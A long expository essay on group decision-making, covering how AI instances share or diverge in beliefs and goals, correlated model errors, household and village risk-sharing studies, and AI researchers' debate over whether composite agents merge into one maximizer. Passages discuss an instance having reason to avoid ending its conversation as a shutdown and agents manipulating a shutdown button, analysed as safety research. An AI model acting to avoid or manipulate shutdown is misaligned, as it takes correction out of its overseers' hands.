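Even with identical prompts, two instances may reason differently, because the model picks each word partly at random. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then asked for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

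Reasoning gives an instance no new information about the world, so it wouldn't change an ideal Bayesian's probabilities. In practice it acts like private information, and instances can reduce the difference between their beliefs by sharing their reasoning as well as their documents. Some models' answers hardly vary. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) sampled 30 answers to each question from Claude Opus 4.6 and found them almost identical.

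Memory works the same way if it consists of stored text that an instance loads into its context, because another instance can load the same text. Further training, however, changes the weights. If the shop trains one copy on its own past deliveries, the two copies no longer apply the same function, and giving them the same documents may not make them agree. The shop could try to restore agreement by putting the past deliveries in the other copy's context, but reading them may not have the same effect as training on them.

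### Equal beliefs and different aims

Two instances can agree on every probability and still want different things. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses legal liability for AI agents, calls a goal indexical if it counts for an agent only when that agent achieves it. "Finish my task" is indexical. When two instances receive this same instruction, "my task" refers to a different job for each.

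Perfect copies can therefore come into conflict. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes two functionally identical clones that each want the same scarce resource for themselves. Likewise, if two instances need the same processor, agreeing on how long each job will take doesn't settle which should go first. As in Harsanyi's group, somebody has to choose weights for their utilities.

It is uncertain whether AI systems will have goals about the particular copy that holds them. *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes these from goals about outcomes, which any copy can pursue on behalf of the others. It takes no firm view on which kind to expect, but points out that developers often run copies of a model in many places during training, which will influence the goals the model forms.

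The answer affects how we should count agents. If all instances of a model share the same goals, they lose little when one conversation ends, but if each conversation has its own goal, ending it may be a shutdown that the instance has reason to avoid.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Much of the evidence that AI models think alike concerns their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When two related Llama models, one of which could also process images, were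 both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, so further training can leave most errors in place.

Agreement is higher still within one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 estimation problems with numerical answers. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and those of two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. If the correlation is ρ, then N answers are worth about

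N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1. Averaging thirty reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging independent, unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate made the instances agree much more closely but hardly changed the error they shared. These were fairly small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest ones.

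Combining different models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

People who combine reports from several instances can easily mistake repetition for evidence. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had instances of a model report on the same source document and combined their reports as if they were independent. The resulting range of likely values contained the truth 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range had become much too narrow. The problem disappeared when Bara kept the number of reports fixed but drew them from 16 separate sources.

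The shop could make the same mistake with its two instances. Once both have read both documents, each gives the delivery a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying their odds would give 2.25 to 1, or 69%, but both answers use the same evidence, so the shop should base its estimate on the combined documents and not treat the second answer as further evidence.

Copies can make correlated errors without having coherent shared beliefs. Suppose every copy overestimates the probability of whatever event it is asked about. One copy, asked whether a delivery will be on time, answers 60%. Another with the same documents, asked whether it will be late, also answers 60%. The two will take opposite sides of a bet. Each will pay 55 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the event it was asked about happens, so together they pay $1.10 and get back exactly $1.

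Coherent copies can also be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Copies of this forecaster would never bet against each other, but they would all lose money to anyone else.

### Testing two instances

A designer can use the following procedure to look for a conflict between instances:

1. Ask each instance for its probability, giving it only its own context. Use a fresh session with no mention of payoffs, and average the answers to several repetitions and wordings. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) measures beliefs in a similar way, averaging five answers per case.
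2. Give both instances both contexts, in different orders, and ask again.
3. Look for a price at which one instance would buy a ticket on the event and the other would sell it. The gap between their probabilities should be clearly larger than the variation between repeated answers.
4. Check whether each answer from the first step is the right average of the answers the instance would give after seeing the other document.

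Suppose the shop gets these results, and repeated answers vary by only a point or two.

| Documents in context | Records instance | Weather instance |
|---|---|---|
| Its own document only | 75% | 40% |
| Both documents, record first | 66% | 66% |
| Both documents, its own first | 66% | 54% |

The first row doesn't count against a common prior, because the instances have different information. Both would accept a bet with each other at 57 cents, but each should reconsider when it learns that the other is willing. The second row isn't strong evidence for a common prior, because two instances with the same weights and the same text will agree even if the model is incoherent.

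In the third row, the records instance would buy the ticket at 60 cents and the weather instance would sell it at that price, each expecting to gain 6 cents. Both have the same two documents and no other information to share. No common prior accounts for both answers unless the order of the documents is evidence.

The fourth step can reveal a problem even when the order makes no difference. Suppose the records instance gives a storm forecast a 50% chance, and would answer 66% after a storm forecast and 90% after a clear one. Its answer before seeing the forecast should be the average of the two, 78%, so its answer of 75% is 3 points too low.

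The designer should also offer the bet itself to fresh copies of the instances, since a model may not act on the probability it states. The bet has to pay into separate accounts. If both instances only want the shop to do well, neither has a reason to care which of them wins. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent can also act on stated beliefs that violate the rules of probability.

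The shop can remove this conflict by always using the same order, or by averaging the answers from both orders, which gives 60%. It would still need to check other questions, because two instances that pass on a few may fail on a longer list. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events to a test can raise the profit a bookmaker could guarantee, but never lower it.

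## Testing real groups by their choices

An outside observer usually can't see a group's probabilities or its members' utilities, but may see what the group buys, which risks it takes and how it divides the proceeds.

An observer with good enough records could test for expected utility directly. One test is to measure how much a group values an extra dollar in one state relative to an extra dollar in another state with the same total, first when the group is poor and again when it is rich. The ratio should stay the same, but it changed for Ida and Max when she had logarithmic utility and he had square-root utility. *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2014) derives three general tests that require knowing how demand for dollars in each state varies with prices, income and probabilities.

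Few real groups leave such records. Economists have therefore tested narrower predictions on households and villages, and expected utility itself mostly in the laboratory.

### Which partner receives the money

If a couple has one fixed utility function, its spending depends on prices and on the partners' total income, but not on which of them receives it. Economists call this prediction income pooling. It is hard to test with ordinary earnings, because a parent who cuts their hours to look after a child earns less and also has different things to buy.

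In the late 1970s, the United Kingdom transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, used this as a natural experiment and found that families then spent more on children's clothing. Later work with household-level data on many kinds of goods found that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense. Married couples without children showed no similar shift, so a general change in tastes or prices probably wasn't the cause. But the allowance had also changed from a tax reduction to a direct payment, and parents might spend a payment for children differently from money saved through slightly lower taxes, whichever of them receives it.

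A couple can fail this test without wasting any money. Suppose Nadia and Tom have 100 dollars, each gets logarithmic utility from what they spend on themselves, and Nadia's weight equals her share of their income. She then gets 60 dollars if she earns 60 and 40 if she earns 40, and Tom gets the rest. Neither division could be changed to make both better off. But a couple with one fixed utility function would have no reason to switch between them, since it can afford the same things in both cases.

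*Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) gives a test for this kind of couple, which maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with weights that may depend on prices and incomes. The test uses a property of single consumers called symmetry. Suppose the price of coffee rises by a dollar and a consumer gets just enough extra money to be no worse off. The consumer's purchases of bread then change by the same amount as their purchases of coffee would if the price of bread rose by a dollar, with the same kind of compensation.

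In a couple, a price change can also shift the weights, which moves spending towards what the favoured partner wants. The extra effect on each good is how far the price shifts the weights multiplied by how far a shift in the weights changes purchases of that good. An efficient couple can therefore violate symmetry, but only in this pattern.

Using surveys of household spending in Canada, Browning and Chiappori obtained these results:

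| Prediction | One-person households | Two-person households |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Not rejected | Rejected |
| Income pooling | Doesn't apply | Rejected |
| Efficient sharing with weights that can change | Doesn't apply | Not rejected |

The people living alone are a control. If couples had violated symmetry only because people shop inconsistently, people living alone should have too. The last row is weaker evidence, because a model that allows more patterns is harder to reject. Using a French household survey, François Bourguignon and colleagues had also rejected the single-agent model but not efficiency.

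Some households seem to be inefficient. Christopher Udry found that households in Burkina Faso farmed women's plots less intensively than otherwise similar men's plots. If returns diminish, moving some labour or fertilizer to the women's plots would have produced more for the household to share, so no weights on the members' utilities can explain the difference.

A couple can pass the income-pooling test without taking both partners into account. If one partner made every decision to suit himself, the couple's spending still wouldn't depend on who earned the money.

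### Own harvests and the village total

Weights that follow income can be efficient each year and still be a bad arrangement over many years. Suppose Nadia and Tom earn 100 dollars between them, and Nadia is equally likely to earn 60 or 40 of it. Both would prefer a sure 50 to an even chance of 60 or 40. To share this risk efficiently, they have to fix their weights before they know who will earn more. Each person's consumption then depends only on their total income, by the mutuality principle.

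Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, tested this prediction with data on about 40 households in each of three poor farming villages from 1975 to 1984. The villages suited the test because households farmed different soils and crops, so their incomes didn't rise and fall together much. Townsend estimated how much a household's consumption changed with its own income, holding the village's average consumption fixed. This number would be zero under full insurance and one if the household simply consumed what it earned.

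When Townsend analyzed each household separately, measuring consumption by food and clothing, the estimate was statistically compatible with zero for 96 of 133 households and significantly below one for 116. These estimates are imprecise because each household supplied at most ten yearly observations, so Townsend also pooled the households in each village. In the pooled data, an extra 100 rupees of total income or crop profit went with at most 14 rupees of extra consumption, and typically about 5. For wages and for profits from crafts or livestock, the typical figure was 11 rupees. Many of these effects were statistically significant, so Townsend rejected full insurance but called it a surprisingly good benchmark.

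The landless were less well insured, especially in Aurepalle. The table gives the extra consumption that went with 100 rupees of extra income.

| Village | Landless households | Farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 36 | 4 |
| Shirapur | 11 | 9 |
| Kanzara | 12 | 9 |

Smooth consumption isn't proof that a village acts as one agent, because a household could achieve much of it alone by saving in good years. Townsend cites earlier studies in which these households handled most income fluctuations through credit and relied little on sales of assets and stored grain. In Aurepalle, gifts and loans sometimes exceeded a household's entire consumption. That suggests real sharing, though a loan that the borrower always repays in full provides less insurance than a gift.

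The test also concerns only how villagers divide what they have. Consumption data don't show whether the village chooses among risky crops as an expected-utility maximizer.

### Villagers who differ in risk tolerance

Townsend's pooled test assumes that all households are equally tolerant of risk. Mazzocco and Saini (2008), in *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, show that such tests can reject efficient sharing even when it occurs.

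For example, suppose a cautious household and a bold one pool everything and split every gain and loss 40 to 60, in proportion to their risk tolerances. The bold household also grows a riskier crop. In a good year, its income rises by 80 sacks of grain and the cautious household's by 20, so the bold household consumes 60 more sacks and the cautious one 40 more. A researcher who assumes equal tolerances expects each to consume 50 more. The bold household's income rose by 30 more than the average and its consumption by 10 more, so to the researcher it seems to have kept part of its windfall.

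Mazzocco and Saini used data from the same Indian villages and strongly rejected equal risk preferences. With a method that allowed these preferences to differ, they still rejected efficient sharing within whole villages but no longer rejected it within castes. They concluded that the caste was the group that shared risk.

Much of the contrast between their method and the standard one came from errors in the published version. Shrinivas and Fafchamps (2018), in a comment with the same title, found that a table had presented the effect of village spending as the effect of a household's own income. The caste tests had also used village averages where they needed caste averages. This is how often the standard test, which assumes equal preferences, rejected efficient sharing at each stage of the correction:

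| Standard test | Villages | Castes |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3 of 3 | 13 of 13 |
| With the right labels | 3 of 3 | 7 of 13 |
| With caste averages as well | 3 of 3 | 5 of 13 |
| Also adjusted for running many tests | 2 of 3 | 1 of 13 |

The last adjustment matters because 13 independent tests at the 10% level have about a 75% chance of producing at least one rejection even if every caste shares risk efficiently. After these corrections, allowing for different risk preferences barely changes the results for castes. The standard test already suggests that castes share risk better than villages do.

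Some of the castes may have passed because there was too little data to detect a failure. For one caste in Aurepalle, the estimated effect of own income was −0.02 with a standard error of 0.13. This is compatible with both full insurance and households keeping a fifth of any change in their income.

*Heterogeneity and risk sharing in village economies* (Chiappori, Samphantharak and colleagues, 2014) also found large differences in risk aversion among households in Thai villages, and couldn't reject full risk sharing. The study inferred each household's risk aversion from its consumption by assuming full risk sharing, so the estimates are reliable only if that assumption holds. If it does, a policy that removed village-wide risk would help the average household but hurt the least risk-averse ones, which the others in effect pay to bear that risk.

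### Groups in the laboratory

An experimenter can set the odds, which removes disagreements about probability, and can test the same people alone and in groups. A common test offers two choices. The first is between 30 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 45 dollars. The second is between a 25% chance of 30 dollars and a 20% chance of 45 dollars. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, so an expected-utility maximizer who takes the 30-dollar option in the first choice also takes it in the second. Many people switch to the 45-dollar option. Economists call this a common-ratio inconsistency, and like Allais's example, it violates the independence axiom.

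In *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?* (1999), Bone, Hey and Suckling gave such choices to individuals and to pairs who had to agree. The pairs were inconsistent in a very similar pattern to individuals. With one exception, taking part in a group didn't make people's own choices more consistent either. Ian Bateman and Alistair Munro, who studied couples, and Bettina Rockenbach and colleagues also found that groups violated expected utility about as often as individuals.

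Discussion helps more when one answer is demonstrably right. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (2016) compared Allais problems with problems in which one option stochastically dominated another, meaning that it was better by a standard everyone could check. For example, a 50% chance of $20 dominates a 40% chance of $20. The experiment separated the effect of talking from the effect of combining votes, under both majority rule and unanimity. Talking made choices more rational in the dominance problems but had no effect in the Allais problems, where people can't prove each other wrong. Combining votes affected choices in both kinds of problem, making them more rational in some cases but not others.

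A simple case shows how voting can make matters worse. Three people face the common-ratio choices, and only the third is inconsistent.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 30 | 30 |
| Second member | 45 | 45 |
| Third member | 30 | 45 |
| Majority | 30 | 45 |

The group is inconsistent even though two of its three members are consistent. If the second member also chose the 30 dollars both times, the majority's choices would be consistent and the third member's inconsistency wouldn't show in them.

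If all three were expected-utility maximizers with strict preferences, each would vote the same way both times, and so would the majority. A group that fails this test under majority rule therefore has at least one inconsistent member. This inference is weaker for pairs who bargain over how to share a prize, since Lena and Otto violated independence even though each was coherent. But when pairs fail in almost the same way as individuals, the failure more likely comes from the individuals than from the bargaining.

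### Why the same failure can have different causes

Outside the laboratory, several causes can produce the same data. Suppose there are two farmers with logarithmic utility, and each year one of them harvests 100 sacks of grain while the other harvests nothing. The one with the harvest always keeps 60 sacks and gives the other 40. They fail Townsend's test, because each consumes more when their own crop succeeds even though the total never changes.

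| Possible cause | How it leads to 60 and 40 | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Different beliefs | Each gives their own crop a 60% chance, and they bet on it | Probabilities they state before planting |
| Changing weights | They bargain after each harvest, and having grain gives more bargaining power | A division that depends on this year's harvest but not on earlier ones |
| Weak enforcement | The lucky farmer would leave if asked for more than 40 | More equal sharing where leaving costs more |
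| Incoherent members | Each eats more than planned when the grain is in their own store | The same habit in farmers who live alone |

If the cause is different beliefs, the farmers have divided the grain efficiently given those beliefs, and both would expect to be worse off with equal shares. Townsend's model assumes that everyone has the same information, so a researcher who uses it would count such a bet as a lack of insurance.

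Weak enforcement is harder to separate from changing weights, because it can cause the weights to change. A group may persuade a lucky member to stay by giving that member more weight, which lasts until someone else has to be persuaded. Past luck then affects today's division, which it wouldn't if the members bargained afresh every year. A model of this kind fits data from the three Indian villages significantly better than either full insurance or no sharing. Weak enforcement is therefore a plausible reason for the small income effects Townsend found, but the comparison didn't include a model in which villagers disagree about the odds.

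## Whether the parts would contract to become one maximizer

A group that isn't an expected-utility maximizer may have a reason to become one. If the way it makes decisions now wastes opportunities, its members could all gain by signing a contract to change it. AI researchers have debated how widely this reasoning applies, partly because it bears on whether an advanced AI system made of competing parts would end up acting as a single agent.

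### A committee that nobody can exploit

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes a committee that changes its pizza order only if no member objects. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. But it won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, so it keeps whichever it has.

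The pepperoni lover would still veto the swap if the mushroom pizza came with free olives that both members like, so the committee isn't indifferent between the two pizzas. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function over pizzas represents them.

Nobody can exploit the committee, however. To drain money from it, a trader would have to lead it through a cycle of swaps that ends where it began, but at least one member would lose from one of the swaps and veto it. Wentworth also shows the converse, that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options match those of some committee whose members all have vetoes. So a system that can't be exploited doesn't necessarily have a single utility function.

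Financial markets are his main example. Traders don't spontaneously give each other their wealth, so a market has no preference between two distributions of it. But the distribution affects which trades the market accepts, just as Lena and Otto's choice of gambles depended on who held most of the money.

### Gains that vetoes block

Nate Soares, another AI researcher, replied that such a group passes up certain gains and that competent members wouldn't let it do so. Suppose outsiders offer Alice and Bob two trades.

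| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| One trade | −1 pepper | +2 mushrooms |
| The other trade | +3 peppers | −2 mushrooms |
| Both trades, after which Alice gives Bob a pepper | +1 pepper | +1 pepper |

Alice vetoes one trade and Bob vetoes the other, so they end up with nothing. If they accept both and Alice gives Bob a pepper, each is one pepper better off.

The parts can sometimes contract to become one maximizer without side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob will get one offer, which is equally likely to give Alice a million dollars and cost Bob one dollar or to give Bob a million dollars and cost Alice one dollar. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain about half a million dollars.

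The same reasoning can fill in missing preferences. Suppose a travel club will assign Nadia and Tom a trip together to either the coast or the city, with equal chances, and then let them exchange it for the lake. The coast is worth 10 to Nadia and 0 to Tom, the city is worth 0 to Nadia and 10 to Tom, and the lake is worth 6 to each. If both keep their vetoes, Nadia blocks the exchange when they get the coast, and Tom blocks it when they get the city.

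| Plan | Nadia expects | Tom expects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both vetoes | 5 | 5 |
| Always exchange for the lake | 6 | 6 |
| Keep the coast, but exchange the city | 8 | 3 |
| Keep the city, but exchange the coast | 3 | 8 |

Both partners gain by giving up their vetoes and always choosing the lake. The couple used to have no preference between the lake and either of the other two holidays, but now ranks the lake above both. A maximizer of the sum of their utilities would also rank the lake first.

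### What the contract needs

Nadia and Tom signed because they agreed on the chances. Suppose instead that Nadia is 80% sure the club will assign the coast, and Tom is 80% sure it will assign the city. Each then expects 8 from keeping the vetoes and 6 from the lake, so neither will sign. Keeping the vetoes is now equivalent to the hopeful plan, with the club's decision in place of the football match. By their own beliefs, no available plan is better for both, so they have no reason to adopt a single ranking of the three holidays.

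Agreement on the odds isn't enough if the odds favour one side. If both think the coast has an 80% chance, the lake contract leaves Nadia 2 worse off and Tom 4 better off. She will want something in return, such as the right to choose the restaurants, and they have to bargain over how much. Soares accepted that the members' utility functions alone don't determine the answer, because their scales are arbitrary. The members also need some shared idea of a fair deal. One option is to give each party a utility halfway between those of their best and worst possible deals, which doesn't depend on the scales. If they can't agree on any deal, they keep their vetoes.

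The contract also has to be binding, because once the club assigns the coast, Nadia would gain 4 by using her old veto. The prospect of later offers may stop her. If the club makes such offers regularly and breaking the contract would end it, she would lose an expected 1 on every later offer, so she does better to keep her word if she expects more than four of them. This reasoning can fail if both partners know which offer will be the last.

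In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks what could make such agreements hold inside a single mind, where no court enforces them. Later versions of an agent may face strong pressure to break promises that earlier, less informed versions made. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep its present ones. Agents might therefore settle on keeping their past commitments, but he presents this as a research question, not a result.

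In many real systems, the parts clearly haven't made such contracts. Wentworth pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus don't make private deals over the body's energy supply, and that traders in today's financial markets coordinate poorly. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding exploitation, but his claim was about members intelligent enough to notice the gains and motivated enough to pursue them.

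### Avoiding waste without completing preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training AI agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they won't spend resources to influence when it happens. This safeguard relies on incomplete preferences, so it might disappear if capable agents tend to fill in the preferences they lack.

Thornley objects that the waste comes from the veto rule, not from incompleteness. Suppose Nadia and Tom hold the coast holiday, can swap it for the city, and can then swap the city for the coast with free breakfast, which both like. Under the veto rule, Nadia blocks the first swap and they never get the breakfast. But a group with incomplete preferences doesn't have to refuse every swap it doesn't prefer. It only needs a policy that keeps it from ending up with something worse than it could have had, such as never choosing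 an option worse than one it has already turned down. With this policy, Nadia and Tom can swap the coast for the city without risk of later accepting the coast with a smaller room.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this into a general rule for agents who plan ahead. The agent lists the plans open to it, discards any that is worse than another, and picks any of the rest. In the breakfast example, it discards the plain coast holiday and picks either the city or the coast with breakfast. Petersen proves that an agent who follows the rule never carries out a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have chosen. This also holds under uncertainty if the agent uses a suitable method to plan backwards from the end.

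Petersen criticized an argument by Wentworth and David Lorell that incomplete preferences lead agents to play dominated strategies, meaning strategies worse than some available alternative. He thinks their argument assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it strictly prefers the alternative.

Wentworth replied in the comments that the rule only moves the completion to the start. In the travel club example, Petersen's rule discards the plan of keeping both vetoes, because always taking the lake is better for both partners. It allows any of the other three plans, but each is what a maximizer with fixed weights would do. Always taking the lake fits equal weights, and keeping the coast but exchanging the city fits a couple that counts Nadia twice as much as Tom. Once the couple has picked a plan, an observer can't distinguish the couple from a maximizer. Wentworth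 argued that for shutdown, we care about what the agent does after it picks a plan, and it might pick one that involves manipulating the button.

Petersen answered that picking an option doesn't show a preference for it. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it would have been just as willing to go to the water. Even with a little more water on offer, it might still choose the hay, whereas an indifferent mule would then choose the water. He added that Thornley's proposal doesn't depend on this rule alone, because it includes other requirements to stop the agent from manipulating the button.

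The two also differ over how long the gaps last. Petersen proves that if an agent discovers new choices it hadn't foreseen, but no new outcomes, its choices stay as open as before. New outcomes can close some gaps but not all. Suppose an agent can compare any two beach holidays and any two city holidays, but never a beach holiday with a city one. Its choice between the best beach holiday and the best city holiday stays open, however many unforeseen choices or outcomes it discovers.

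This means a group can leave its weights unsettled between plans. But members who can foresee their choices have a reason to plan for them together. When Nadia and Tom bargained separately over tickets and restaurants, they used different weights each time, and both expected less than they could have had from one joint plan. So Thornley and Petersen seem right that avoiding waste doesn't require complete preferences in advance. Wentworth is right that, for members with shared beliefs, an efficient plan for a known set of choices will look like one maximizer's plan.

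### Ngo's case against merging

Ngo accepts that members may want to join forces but doubts that they should do so by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to how much they get. The merged agent then gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so the smallest bribe could make it give everything to either of them.

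Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide who gets the higher weight. But an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, and whoever loses has a strong incentive to break the deal.

Ngo also objects that members can lie about what they want. Suppose Nadia and Tom agree to add their utilities with equal weights, and the lake has the highest total, 12. If Tom says the city is worth 20 to him instead of 10, its total rises to 20 and they go there. Nadia can exaggerate too, and then the choice depends on who exaggerates more.

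Ngo therefore proposes that members bargain over incentive-compatible procedures, which each member does best by following honestly, instead of over outcomes or weights. His best-known example is "I cut, you choose", where one person divides a cake and the other picks a piece. He also suggests giving each member sole control over one type of decision, picking a member at random to decide, or voting between two options. Such procedures can handle problems that nobody foresaw when the members agreed to use them.

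They have drawbacks of their own, and the cutter in "I cut, you choose" can sometimes gain by acting strategically. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob likes only chocolate. If Alice knows Bob's tastes, she can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice gets nearly three quarters of the cake.

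When people control separate decisions, they can miss an outcome that is better for one of them and no worse for the other. Suppose Nadia chooses tonight's tickets and Tom chooses the restaurant. With the same utilities as before, she picks the opera, worth 10 to her and 0 to him, and he picks pizza, worth 2 to him and 0 to her. Going to the football match and then eating sushi would be worth 10 in total to each of them. Nadia would lose nothing and Tom would gain 8, so by Soares's argument they again have a reason to make a side deal.

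Ngo then sketches an agent whose parts settle their beliefs through a prediction market, bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He suspects that expected-utility maximizers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something similar, but describes the work as vague and tentative.

### Whether a coherent group must satisfy independence

Both *Coalitional agency* and Ngo's later work draw on Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who rejects the independence axiom. Garrabrant argues that rational agents should be able to commit to values such as fairness because of an agreement they made earlier, or even one they would have made. A group could then rationally prefer a fair coin toss to either of its outcomes, as Diamond wanted.

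A group like this has to remember its agreements. Suppose Nadia and Tom can have only the coast or the city, and rank lotteries by the product of their expected utilities. A fair toss scores 5 × 5 = 25, and choosing either holiday for certain scores 0. If the toss gives them the coast and they apply the rule again, a new toss scores 25 and the coast still scores 0, so they will keep tossing forever unless they treat the first toss as binding. On Garrabrant's view, the couple therefore needs the same ability to keep promises as they would need for the contract that would turn them into one maximizer.

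### Replies in defence of the weighted sum

One commenter objected that Ngo's cake example doesn't take the utilities seriously. If Alice values cake in proportion to its amount, she should accept no cake half the time in return for slightly more than twice as much the other half. Suppose she and Bob have 12 dollars, and a coin flip decides whose cakes cost 1 dollar each and whose cost 2. If they split the money equally, each gets 6 cakes or 3, an average of 4.5. If they spend it all on the 1-dollar cakes, each gets 12 or none, an average of 6. If each extra cake is instead worth less than the one before, a weighted sum of their utilities can favour sharing anyway.

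Ngo agreed with the arithmetic but replied that the deal fails if the bargaining is not ideal. Alice and Bob would each have a strong incentive to deceive the other while bargaining, and whoever learned that they would get no more cake would want to leave. Outsiders could also interfere. For example, a friend of Alice's might sell the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's money to Alice.

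Another commenter argued that two AIs that merge can build a single maximizer. They should want a result that they can't both improve on, and every such result maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities. They may need a coin toss to choose between two maximizers that are optimal for the same weights. This argument is correct for members who share beliefs and can commit to any plan. It doesn't answer Ngo's point about lying, because a group can't carry out a plan that depends on its members' true utilities if it can't find out what they are.

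### When contracting produces one maximizer

The argument for merging is strongest when the members can inspect each other. Two programs that can read each other's code might verify each other's utilities and promises, while two people usually have to rely on reputation or a court. The members must also sign before they know whom the contract will favour. Nadia, for example, has nothing to gain from giving up her veto after the club has assigned the coast.

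The parts must agree on how likely they are to face each choice they expect. If they don't, an efficient contract generally shifts weight towards whoever predicts better, and the group then has one utility function only if that function can vary with the state of the world. The parts must also apply the same weights to everything the contract covers, including choices they didn't foresee. This is easier for partners who divide money and have exponential utility, because they can agree on which ventures to take and settle the fixed payments between them later.

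---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: the researcher's note reports that the tool refused* Why Not Subagents? *(S2) as "not to be used" and said not to look for it elsewhere. I took that to cover the copy supplied here, so I left out its pizza table and the calculation of the contract probabilities, and used a holiday example of my own instead. If you confirm that the source may be used, that material still needs to be added.*

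## Judging a composite AI system

Some AI systems consist of several parts that each choose or evaluate. The parts may be separate instances, such as a team that writes software together. Some researchers also treat a single neural network as a composite of competing tendencies learned in training. Teams are much easier to examine because we can question each instance separately and read its messages. Work on parts inside one network is still mostly theoretical.

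### Parts inside one network

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) models each part as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as possible next words. The distribution describes what the part would do if it alone controlled the output. It also represents the part's preferences, because the part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome.

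The network combines its parts by geometric pooling, which fits how language models choose words. The last layer scores every possible word, and the network exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. If each score is a weighted sum of the parts' log-probabilities for that word, these probabilities are the geometric pool of the parts.

Let Pᵢ be part i's own distribution and P the pool. The part benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under Pᵢ. The gain is

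Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. The last term measures how far the pool is from the part's distribution, and it is never negative. A part can therefore benefit only if the pool is less spread out than the part's distribution.

With two outcomes, two parts that differ can't both benefit from pooling. Suppose one part would answer a question 60% of the time and otherwise refuse, and another would answer 90% of the time. With equal weights, the pool answers 79% of the time. The first part gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. The pool always lies between the two parts, so if both favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

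Linear pooling can't benefit every part either, no matter how many outcomes there are. An average of different distributions is more spread out than those distributions are on average, so the weighted average of the parts' gains is negative and at least one part loses.

All the parts can gain when there are three or more outcomes and pooling is geometric. Suppose both parts usually answer, but the first sometimes adds a joke and the second sometimes adds a warning.

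| | Plain answer | Joke | Warning | Expected utility for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.33 (first part) |
| Second part alone | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | −0.33 (second part) |
| Geometric pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.20 |
| Linear pool | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.56 |
| Always a plain answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | −0.11 |

Each part gains about 0.13 under geometric pooling and loses about 0.23 under linear pooling. Geometric pooling lets each part nearly veto the other's speciality, which leaves the plain answer that both like. Lee and colleagues prove that groups in which every part benefits exist for any number of parts and any weights that don't give everything to one part. They also prove that for some sets of parts, no choice of weights benefits them all.

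### Whether log-probability is a utility

The last row of the table raises a problem, because each part's own utility would be highest if the network always gave a plain answer. Each part could get that result alone, by never joking or never warning. So the parts aren't maximizing the utility that the model gives them, and neither is the pool, which still jokes about 1% of the time.

We could add the entropy of a distribution P to each part's utility as a reward for variety. The value of P to part i would then be −KL(P‖Pᵢ), which is zero when P is the part's own distribution and negative otherwise. No part could gain from joining a pool under this utility, so the positive result depends on leaving the reward out.

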